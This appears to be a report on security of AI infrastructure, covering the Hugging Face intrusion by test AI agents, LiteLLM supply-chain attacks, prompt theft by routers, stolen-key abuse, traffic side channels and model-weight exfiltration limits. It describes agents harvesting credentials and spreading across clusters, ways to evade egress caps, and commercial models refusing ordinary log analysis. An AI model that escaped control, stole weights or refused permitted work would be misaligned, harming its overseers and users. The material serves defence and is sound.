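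In July 2025, Wiz researchers disclosed a serious flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit. One of its helper programs accepted settings from the container image, the package from which a container starts. A malicious image could make the helper load the attacker's code and run it as administrator on the host, outside any container. On a cloud service that runs customers' own images, one customer could have reached the models and data of every other customer on the machine. NVIDIA released a fix, and operators who could not update immediately could turn off the helper.

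A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on top of a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones. An attacker who breaks the kernel inside a virtual machine still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to get out. Such flaws are rarer because hypervisors generally handle far fewer kinds of request than kernels do. The host can assign a GPU to the virtual machine, which then runs its own copy of the driver. An attacker whose image exploits the toolkit then gains control of only that virtual machine. However, virtual machines use some extra memory, start more slowly and give the operator less freedom to share GPUs.

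Containers are usually enough to separate the parts of a company's own service. A virtual machine is a better boundary when the code comes from someone else, such as customers' images, uploaded models that include Python code, or programs that an AI agent writes and runs. But a virtual machine does not protect against someone with the right cloud credentials. Wiz describes how attackers with access to Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers across many machines, can use a cloud provider's management functions to run commands as administrator on the underlying machines.

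### The Hugging Face breach

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The intrusion shows how a loading fault and weak isolation combine.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in this process and ran code on one of the worker machines. The company's first notice described both weaknesses as ways of running code, but Elastic, a security software company, draws on Hugging Face's later timeline to report that one disclosed files from the worker and the other ran code. Both weaknesses were in a loader that took instructions from a configuration file inside the dataset, which is the same basic fault found in programs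 that open pickle files.

The agents then gained control of the machine that hosted the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials from it, and used them to enter several other internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and it checked that its published packages and container images were clean. When it published the notice on 16 July, it was still investigating whether they had reached customers' data.

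A company that processes strangers' files has to expect that one of those files will eventually run code. The more damaging failure was that code on a worker could reach credentials for other clusters. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws much the same lesson and recommends isolating whatever executes code, giving each service as few rights as possible and using short-lived credentials. This advice applies to any attacker, but AI attackers' speed leaves defenders less time.

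Hugging Face closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model itself also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside company.

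### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application use more than 100 language models through one interface. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that it is present in 36% of cloud environments. A gateway is an attractive target because it holds the model suppliers' keys and often has other credentials on the same machine.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. A criminal group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. In its *Security Update* (2026), the LiteLLM project says it believes that credentials stolen in that attack gave access to its publishing account. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and did not change LiteLLM's source code.

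The malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, it ran only when a program used the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough, as Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. Because of a mistake by the attackers, this file kept starting new copies of Python until the computer crashed. One such crash led researchers at FutureSearch to discover the malware, according to the security company Integrity360.

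LiteLLM says that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, while Integrity360 puts the block at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the release. The longer estimate is more likely because FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, found it at 11:48, more than an hour after the release at 10:39. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check whether they were affected.

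Many of those people may not have known they used LiteLLM, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, install it automatically. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe, because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs.

The stolen data provides the best evidence of how far the attack spread. Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company, obtained an archive of 433,909 files, CyberInsider reports. It linked 118,829 of them, all dumps from build runners (the temporary machines on which companies compile and test software), to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, puts the totals at more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, according to Willing (2026) in *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*. The 434,000 figure probably refers to files, not pipelines,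 because it nearly matches Hudson Rock's file count.

The number of companies also needs careful interpretation, because Hudson Rock links the archive to TeamPCP's wider campaign, and some of the files may come from Trivy or other compromised tools. A company's presence in the archive shows that attackers had some of its secrets, but not that they used them. However, the companies include Cisco, Samsung and Airbus's US defence business, and some of the credentials still worked nearly five months later, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

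LiteLLM suffered a separate attack in October. In May, an employee had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file but forgot to revoke the key, as Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The tool needed only permission to propose code changes, but this token gave control of every repository.

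The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers and redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code. A release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and the other to approve it. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own system published version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a Docker image.

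The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to a Wiz estimate cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Some of these downloads probably came from automated systems, so the number of affected organisations is likely lower. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

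Reports in November 2026 do not describe a third poisoned package. An article on the Korean site HeadTopics dates an attack on LiteLLM to 21 November of the previous year, but the date is almost certainly wrong because the version number and the 49,000 downloads match the October attack. Help Net Security also reported in November 2026 that an attacker had exploited a flaw in a running LiteLLM gateway. That intrusion did not depend on a malicious release, and the remedy is to update the gateway.

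### What standard precautions would have stopped

Signing would have helped in March, because the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build system and their packages would have failed a check that they came from it. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images soon afterwards. In October the malicious version came out of the official release system, and Wang says the attacker built and signed it, so customers who checked the signature would probably have found it valid. Signing also doesn't protect against ShadowMQ, because the flaw was in the developers' genuine code.

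Pinning, or specifying the exact version of each package to install, protected users in both attacks as long as they did not move to the malicious version. It works best with a recorded hash, so that nobody can replace the file behind a version number. But everyone has to upgrade eventually, and a project that pinned vLLM before the ShadowMQ fix would have kept the flaw. Wiz suggests also waiting 24 hours before installing any new release. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM packages within hours both times, so this delay would have been enough. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since waiting a day leaves a known flaw open.

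A software bill of materials is a list of every component in a product, including those that other components bring in. Companies could have used one to check quickly whether they had the package involved in either LiteLLM attack, though it would not have blocked the attacks. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that searched old build logs for the bad versions, because many users had no such list. A bill of materials for the finished product could still have omitted the package, since build runners install tools that never become part of the product. Companies therefore also need to record what their build systems install.

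Least privilege means giving each person, program and credential only the access it needs. With no credentials for other clusters within reach, the agents on Hugging Face's worker would have had a much harder time leaving that machine, although least privilege would not have kept malicious code off it. A token that could only propose changes to a few repositories would have denied LiteLLM's attacker control of the release system in October. Credentials that expire within hours would have made most of the secrets stolen in March useless long before August. Companies can do all this without waiting for a supplier, but it takes continual work because people in a hurry tend to grant broad access and forget to take it back.

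## Rented hosts, stolen credentials and network traffic

A company can secure its own gateway, containers and packages and still send every prompt to machines that other companies run. Anyone who controls one of those machines can read what passes through it, and anyone who steals the company's key can run the same models at the company's expense. Both happened repeatedly in the second half of 2026.

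### How many companies can read a prompt

Dozens of companies may run the same open model and compete on price, so many developers buy through a router, a service that takes requests for any model and forwards each one to a host. OpenRouter is a popular example. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超* (一色, 2026) calculates from OpenRouter's public charts that weekly traffic grew from about 4.9 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 115 trillion a year later, across more than 400 models and 80 hosts. Unless the customer specifies a host, OpenRouter picks one by price, availability and similar criteria, so the same request sent twice can go to two companies in two countries.

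The connections between these companies use TLS, the same encryption web browsers use, which protects text only between the two ends of one connection. A router decrypts each request before encrypting it again for the host, so in between it holds the prompt, and any password in it, as plain text. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* (2026) points out that a router can also alter what it forwards without breaking any encryption. This is especially dangerous for AI agents, because the answer may contain a command that the agent will run. Confidential computing can keep a host's staff from reading prompts on the host's machines, but it cannot stop a router from reading them before they get there.

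Joining such a chain takes little effort. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes how a researcher for the SANS Internet Storm Center put a decoy AI service on the internet. Scanners soon found it, and directories of "free" models began listing it under the names of models that developers wanted. Then a real coding agent connected and sent the researcher its conversation history and everything else it was working with.

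### The Dragos experiment

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, tested how often prompts reach people who should not have them. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a secret created as bait, such as a web link, a login, the address of a private code repository or a key to an Amazon Web Services account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that each secret was sent in only one request to one host. The team then watched for anyone who opened the links or tried the keys. Dragos published the results on 19 November, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026).

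If someone uses one of these secrets, a person or program must have seen that prompt somewhere along its route. The secret's use alone does not show where, because a router or reseller may have seen the prompt too. Moore identified leaking resellers by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to someone using the secret. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, which is plausible because a thief inside the router would probably have collected secrets meant for many hosts.

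The team found signs that attackers had broken into three hosts, the first in mid-July. None knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest case, the thief obtained about 200 AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. The thief captured every request Dragos sent to that host in those periods, including some the host had rejected before running a model. This suggests that the thief was copying traffic where it entered the host's network, in which case better protection of the model server would not have helped.

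The thief tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access. These actions produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS in total. Secrets from two of the hosts were also used from the same rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where individuals resell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest prices, turned on ordinary request logging and saved the requests they received. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A key this seller tried had come through a different router, which had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not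 identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could change the answers as well as the cost.

Many hosts offer a setting called zero data retention, under which they promise not to store prompts or answers. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked "zero data retention" or "no data collection", so these settings gave no visible protection. Some of these prompts had gone to American hosts that resold the lab's models. Moore told Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* that a privacy setting binds only the first service that receives the prompt.

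An opened link is weaker evidence than a used password, because an automated crawler may have opened it without anyone reading the prompt. Timing can help show that a link was stored. One large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service, so it must have kept the link. In another case, someone posted a link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted the whole link must have had a stored copy.

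### What OpenRouter did, and what the experiment leaves open

OpenRouter removed three hosts, notified customers who might be affected, and stopped listing 125 endpoints (each a model as offered by one host) as eligible for zero data retention. Some of these lost their eligibility only as a precaution. OpenRouter will now run tests like Moore's permanently and require hosts to pass checks before it lists their endpoints as eligible again.

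Dragos did not name the compromised hosts. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the hosts that OpenRouter removed as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the hosts, but also reports that these three companies had published their own disclosures. The table uses ENTER.CO's summaries of these disclosures.

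| Host | What it reported | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded samples of stored prompts | Three models, June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and took credentials from virtual machines | One DeepSeek model, 21 to 22 October and possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

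Novita reported its own mistake but no break-in, so the three hosts that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. OpenRouter's public list of hosts, *Providers*, had marked Novita as offering zero data retention, but customers could not have learned from that label where their prompts went.

Nobody has counted what real customers lost. Dragos infers that the thieves almost certainly copied real prompts too, because the hosts processed them alongside the test prompts. This inference is reasonable for the late October thefts, in which the thief took all the test prompts and presumably could not tell them from real ones. The experiment also can't show that the other hosts are safe, because a thief who stores prompts without trying the keys in them leaves no trace that Moore's team could detect.

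The most reliable protection Moore recommends is for companies to run models on their own machines, but this is expensive. A company that cannot afford it can buy directly from a large provider, or use a router but choose the host itself. Either option gives up some of the low prices and automatic switching that make routers attractive. Software that removes passwords and keys from prompts before they leave the company is cheaper, but it recognises only known formats and will miss trade secrets. A company can also plant bait secrets, as Dragos did, but these reveal a theft only after it has happened.

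### What a thief does with a stolen key

Anyone who has an API key can use it. If the key is stolen, the host still accepts it, runs the model for the thief and charges the key's owner. Security companies call this LLMjacking, and thieves often resell the access.

In 2024 the security firm Permiso published an AWS key on GitHub to see what would happen. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when someone sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. The prompts came from a sexual role-play service whose subscribers were paying the thief, and a small share of the prompts involved child sexual abuse. Amazon had warned Permiso about the exposed key on the first day and restricted it a few weeks later, but the thief could still use it to run models. An owner who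 receives such a warning should revoke the key at once, even if nobody seems to be using it.

Permiso could read the prompts because it had turned on full logging for its account. Amazon's logs left out prompts and answers by default, and the companies whose hijacked accounts Permiso had investigated earlier had not changed that setting, as Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) explains. With full logging, those companies could have seen what the thieves were doing, but they would also have had another store of sensitive text to protect.

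Resellers try to keep each victim's bill low enough to escape notice. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes proxies that sit between the reseller's customers and the models and spread requests over dozens or hundreds of stolen keys. One proxy held 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. An alarm that reacts only to a sudden jump in spending could miss a thief who uses each account only a little.

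Other thieves run up large bills quickly. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key and a software architect who received a bill for $25,000. When they detect abuse, some AI providers now log affected users out and remove their payment cards. A hard spending limit would cap the loss, but it would also stop the owner's service once the thief reached the limit.

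A company can also give each team a separate key that works only at the company's gateway, so that the supplier's key never leaves the gateway. The company still has to guard the gateway well. Microsoft (2026) studied an attack on a running LiteLLM gateway and found that someone who can run commands there is also well placed to get its master key, its records of users' keys and its database passwords.

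### Breaches at hosting platforms in autumn 2026

Thieves can collect many companies' keys at once from the platforms where developers build and run AI applications. At least 14 such platforms reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Wiz findings cited by Infobae. Wiz listed nine on 30 October and later added five. It also noted unconfirmed social media reports of an attack on another platform, RunPod.

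Public reports describe attackers targeting environment variables, the settings where an application keeps its passwords and keys. An application needs these to start, so the platform has to store them in a form it can read. Anyone with enough access to the platform can therefore read every customer's passwords and keys.

Wiz tracked the keys of two companies that had used one of the affected platforms. In both cases, the first misuse came 30 minutes after the thief obtained the keys. It was a single request from a home internet address that was being used to test keys from several organisations at the same time.

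The thief then made between 14 and 120 calls a day with the first company's key, which Wiz interprets as checks that the key still worked. On the fourth day, the thief made about 800,000 calls to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, in 30 hours, or more than seven a second. About 90% succeeded. The attack ended when the company fixed the problem.

The second company had restricted what its key could do. The key turned up a week later in what looked like a reseller's pool, where one address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. The restrictions may have blocked some of the calls, but more than a million succeeded. Wiz estimates that the two companies' usage together would cost over $100,000 at list prices.

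Other companies' experiences may differ, but in both of these cases days passed between the first test and the heavy use. An owner who treated one unexplained call from a home connection as a warning would have had time to replace the key. Deleting a key from the platform's settings is not enough, because the company that issued the key will still accept it. The owner has to revoke it with that company and create a new one.

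The platform Northflank told customers to assume that attackers had obtained all their environment variables. Another platform, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its breach.

Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group. The same version of the same program had tested the keys of both companies that Wiz followed, but their keys came from the same platform. Three platforms, including OpenCode, reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents, but different attackers could have used such swarms independently. OpenCode and another platform, CommandCode, blamed attempts at distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a more advanced one. Distillation requires many answers, so it could increase demand for stolen keys even if the thieves and the model trainers have no contact with each other.

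### Fireworks AI and Notion

Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, had two separate breaches that autumn. It detected the first on 6 October. An outsider had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables from some customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Fireworks said at the time that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or prompts.

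On 9 November Fireworks reported more serious damage from the same breach. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The incomplete models were probably checkpoints from customers' unfinished training jobs. A checkpoint saved near the end of training can be almost as useful as the finished model. Fireworks also said that evidence linked the breach to a group of cybercriminals.

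The second breach took place on 24 October at a cloud company that hosts machines for Fireworks. A person familiar with the matter said it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Customers of an application that used Fireworks could therefore lose data through a cloud company two steps removed from the application.

Notion's customers were in this position. Notion used Fireworks to run open models and to classify users' questions for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told its partners about unauthorised access, and its developers at first thought only artificial test data was involved, UA.News reports. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files there. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real records might have leaked, and the list of affected data was final on 8 November.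 Notion began telling customers on 9 November.

The Notion leak fits Fireworks' second breach better than its first. The warnings began nine days after the second breach, and a Fireworks spokesperson named Notion among the customers the company was managing the incident with. UA.News, however, attributes the leak to stolen internal credentials, which is how Fireworks described the first breach.

Notion acted quickly once it learned of the breach, but the first notices to its customers came 16 days after the breach. If a user had pasted a working key into a chat, the thieves had more than two weeks to try it. The thieves Wiz followed needed half an hour to try a stolen key. Deleting the files on 3 November could not remove the copies the thieves already had.

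Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI company Cognition, said that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers reach the coding company Cursor, whose online store then distributed a malicious extension. He called this account preliminary, and neither Cursor nor Fireworks has confirmed it. Cursor said the extension could have affected at most 5,000 users.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

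An eavesdropper can learn something from network traffic without breaking into a host. An internet provider, or someone on the same wireless network, cannot read the contents of a TLS connection but can see each packet's size and timing. This information is unusually revealing for chat services because they typically send an answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it.

The common encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to each piece and otherwise preserve its length. If a piece of text has m bytes, its packet has

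s = m + c

bytes, where c stays the same from packet to packet. Suppose c is 90. Packets of 93, 98 and 92 bytes then contain pieces of 3, 8 and 2 bytes. The eavesdropper does not learn the words, but a long answer gives hundreds of lengths and pauses, and answers on the same topic tend to have similar patterns.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested how well a program can recognise these patterns. They asked 28 language models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings and mixed in thousands of unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations using only packet sizes and timing. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means perfect separation.

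Real surveillance is harder because the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also looked at much stricter thresholds. For many of the models, they estimated that with one real case in 10,000 conversations, every flagged conversation would be a real case, but the classifier would find only 5% to 20% of them.

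A government that wants a list of suspects might accept missing most of them. Each person's risk also rises with repeated conversations. If the classifier catches 10% of conversations on the topic, and detections are independent, someone who has ten such conversations has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of being caught at least once. But the eavesdropper has to choose the topic and train a classifier for it in advance.

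Services can respond by adding random filler to each piece of the answer, sending several tokens together, or inserting fake packets. Filler and fake packets use more bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes the text appear less smoothly. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral adopted filler after the researchers warned them. In the *Whisper Leak* tests, each method made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

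The serving software's cache can leak information through timing as well, because the server answers sooner when a prompt starts with text it has recently processed. If processing takes 0.1 milliseconds per token, a prompt whose first 5,000 tokens are in the cache will get its first word of output half a second earlier. If customers share the cache, one customer can send a guess and judge from the delay whether another has recently sent the same text.

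In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether providers share prompt caches between customers. They sent prompts from one account, repeated them from another and compared the response times. Seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches. An attacker can use these timing differences to check a guess at another customer's prompt, but the guess has to match from the first word. This makes the attack useful for confirming a standard document or a company's system prompt, and much less useful for discovering what a stranger typed freely.

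The straightforward remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. The provider must then process the same text separately for each customer who sends it, but each customer still benefits from caching when it repeats its own prompts. A provider could instead keep the shared cache and delay its answers to hide the difference in response time, which would save computing time but give up the faster responses.

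## Data centres, staff and the copying of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, whereas an eavesdropper who studies packet sizes learns a little about one conversation. But the thief first has to move a very large file out of the data centre, and how hard that is depends on the building's network and the people who work there.

### How an AI data centre differs from an ordinary one

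Security teams usually concentrate on traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which they can inspect at the edge. During a training run, however, most traffic stays inside the data centre. Each accelerator uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the accelerators exchange these changes at every step before starting the next. The links between them let one machine write directly to another machine's memory, bypassing that machine's operating system. A device that stopped each message for inspection would leave thousands of accelerators waiting.

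According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, these links lack the usual points for inspecting and blocking traffic. An intruder who reaches the internal network is therefore less likely to be detected than one in an ordinary company's network.

Downtime is also expensive. If 100,000 accelerators rent for $2 an hour each, every idle hour costs $200,000. A company that suspects a break-in would normally disconnect the affected machines, but the operator of a training cluster has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. A crash is weak evidence of an attack because hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Staff may well mistake a crash caused by an attacker for another faulty chip.

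Attackers can also target the power and cooling systems, since computers control the pumps, fans and switches. An attacker who takes over these controls can stop the servers without breaking into any of them. The attacks on supermarket refrigeration in autumn 2026 show what such access allows, although no data centre is among the reported victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) describes attacks on stores in at least nine European countries, where attackers reportedly set some refrigerators to 50°C. Accelerators slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a data centre hit by a similar attack would probably lose computing time but not data.

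### The NIST draft, zone by zone

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for NIST, the US standards institute, which published it as a draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. They build on NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which resemble AI data centres but serve fewer outside users. They divide the data centre into four zones, and the table lists their main points for each.

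| Zone | Contents | Main gaps | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Logins, the AI gateway, machines that transfer data | Long, free-form prompts that ordinary permission checks handle badly; theft of a model's abilities through ordinary queries | Log prompts together with answers; screen prompts; provide capacity for floods of requests |
| Computing | Accelerators, fast links, AI software | Customers on shared hardware; firmware that outlasts a reinstallation; chips that miscalculate without warning | Hardware roots of trust; confidential computing; chip screening; recovery that repeats only the lost work |
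| Data storage | Datasets, checkpoints, finished models | Theft, poisoning, data of unknown origin | Set protection separately for raw data, intermediate data and models; keep histories of access and versions |
| Management | Schedulers, administrators' tools, monitoring | Controllers that can change any server's firmware; more events than staff can follow | Check every user, device and program continuously; require human approval for critical actions |

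Chips can miscalculate without an attacker's involvement, because some defective processors pass the factory's tests and then occasionally return a wrong result with no error message. During training, these errors can corrupt the weights in ways that look much like sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software checks and redundant hardware, which would also catch some deliberate tampering.

The draft lists problems and general remedies more than it sets requirements. It says that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but gives no rate. It names insiders as a critical threat without proposing a limit on how many people should have access. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the power and cooling controls and the staff to a separate project. NIST put these subjects on the agenda of a workshop that month (NIST, *Securing AI Data Center*, 2026).

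Private companies do not have to follow the draft for now. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expect that the final version may become part of government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. They also note that the draft assigns more of the work to operators than to customers or model owners. That is reasonable for firmware and internal networks, which customers cannot access, but an operator cannot decide which of a developer's engineers should be able to read the weights.

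### What existing standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation looked at a narrower case, a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It compared the security needs of such a site with widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001. It found most of their controls still useful, but the standards do not treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as assets with their own security requirements.

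A standard for ordinary backups mainly covers whether the company can restore them after a failure. But a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and it is easy to steal from a backup system that many administrators can read. An attacker could also alter a checkpoint so that the training run resumes from the altered copy after the next crash. The foundation recommends that operators protect checkpoint storage with the same strict access and integrity controls as their most privileged systems.

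It gives similar advice about the management network, which connects the schedulers and the small controllers on each server. One compromised account there can affect the whole cluster, so operators should isolate this network and vet the suppliers of its firmware. Few companies make the hardware, so operators have limited bargaining power with them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that AI data centres depend on some components from China, and recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production elsewhere. Operators can isolate their management networks now, but moving production would take years.

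The foundation also wants operators to agree on names for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, and to write a response plan for each. A plan could settle in advance who may stop a training run and on what evidence, because that is hard to decide for the first time during an incident, with $200,000 at stake every hour. Until there is a dedicated standard, the foundation suggests starting from the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53B and recording where they do not fit. This is probably the quickest route, though each company will then decide what counts as an adequate substitute for the controls that do not fit.

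### How long it takes to copy a model

Model weights are unusual among secrets because of their size. A password fits in a single packet, and a thief can photograph a page of research notes. For weights, the time a thief needs is

T = N × b / R,

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), b is the number of bits used to store each one, and R is the rate of egress, or data leaving the network, in bits per second.

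A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second.

| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bits | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
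| 100 billion parameters, 8 bits | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 28 hours | 3.8 months |

In *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model. Even a thief with complete control of those servers could then not get the weights out in a useful time, but customers would still receive their answers, which are short pieces of text. The cap works against every kind of break-in, including those that use undiscovered flaws, because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

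The cap on outbound data must be enforced by equipment that an intruder on the servers cannot reconfigure, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware enforcement. It also calls for operators to set the cap according to the model's size. Anthropic already limits outbound data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

A busy service needs a fairly high cap on outgoing data. If a data centre sends out 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, its ordinary answers total 1 megabyte per second and match the size of the weights in 11.6 days. But a thief who used the whole cap would leave no capacity for customers, whose complaints would expose the theft within minutes. A thief who used only 1% to avoid notice would need more than three years, by which time the model would be obsolete. The cap therefore protects best when it is only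 slightly above normal traffic.

Operators can lower the cap further by compressing answers before they leave. If text shrinks to a quarter of its size, the cap can too, and a thief using all of it needs 46 days instead of 11.6. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes restricting the most capable models to answering questions within a strict bit limit, while a less capable model outside writes the full text for the user. This could make the cap very tight, but the user would get text from the weaker model.

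### Copies, exits and approvals

R in the formula is the sum of the transfer rates across every exit. If ten connections are each capped at 1 megabyte per second, a thief using all of them can copy the trillion-parameter model in 28 hours. The rates also add up across copies in different places, since a thief can take part of the file from each. A developer with three copies can watch their exits much more closely than one with three hundred. Keeping old checkpoints that nobody needs also adds to the risk.

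Some connections out of a data centre have to be fast. Guo and Tomlinson describe training runs that span several data centres, with dedicated fibre linking their accelerators. Capping the data rate on that fibre would stop the training, so the operator has to treat the sites and the fibre as a single protected area, encrypt the traffic between sites, and apply the cap to data leaving that area.

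Developers also sometimes need to send weights out at full speed, for example to start serving a new model from a cloud company's machines. Whoever can authorise such a transfer can bypass the cap. If a second person must approve it, one stolen account or one dishonest engineer is not enough to bypass the cap. The approvals must be independent, though, since a thief who holds two engineers' tokens can give both, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. A physical key for each approver and a waiting period before large transfers would make that harder.

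### Ways around an egress cap

A thief can copy a model faster by compressing its weights. Storing each parameter in 2 bits instead of 8 cuts the copying time to a quarter, though it somewhat lowers the model's quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that heavy compression can reduce the time for a theft from months to days. Weights are harder than text to compress losslessly, but a thief does not need an exact copy. An operator should therefore calculate the cap on outbound data from the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

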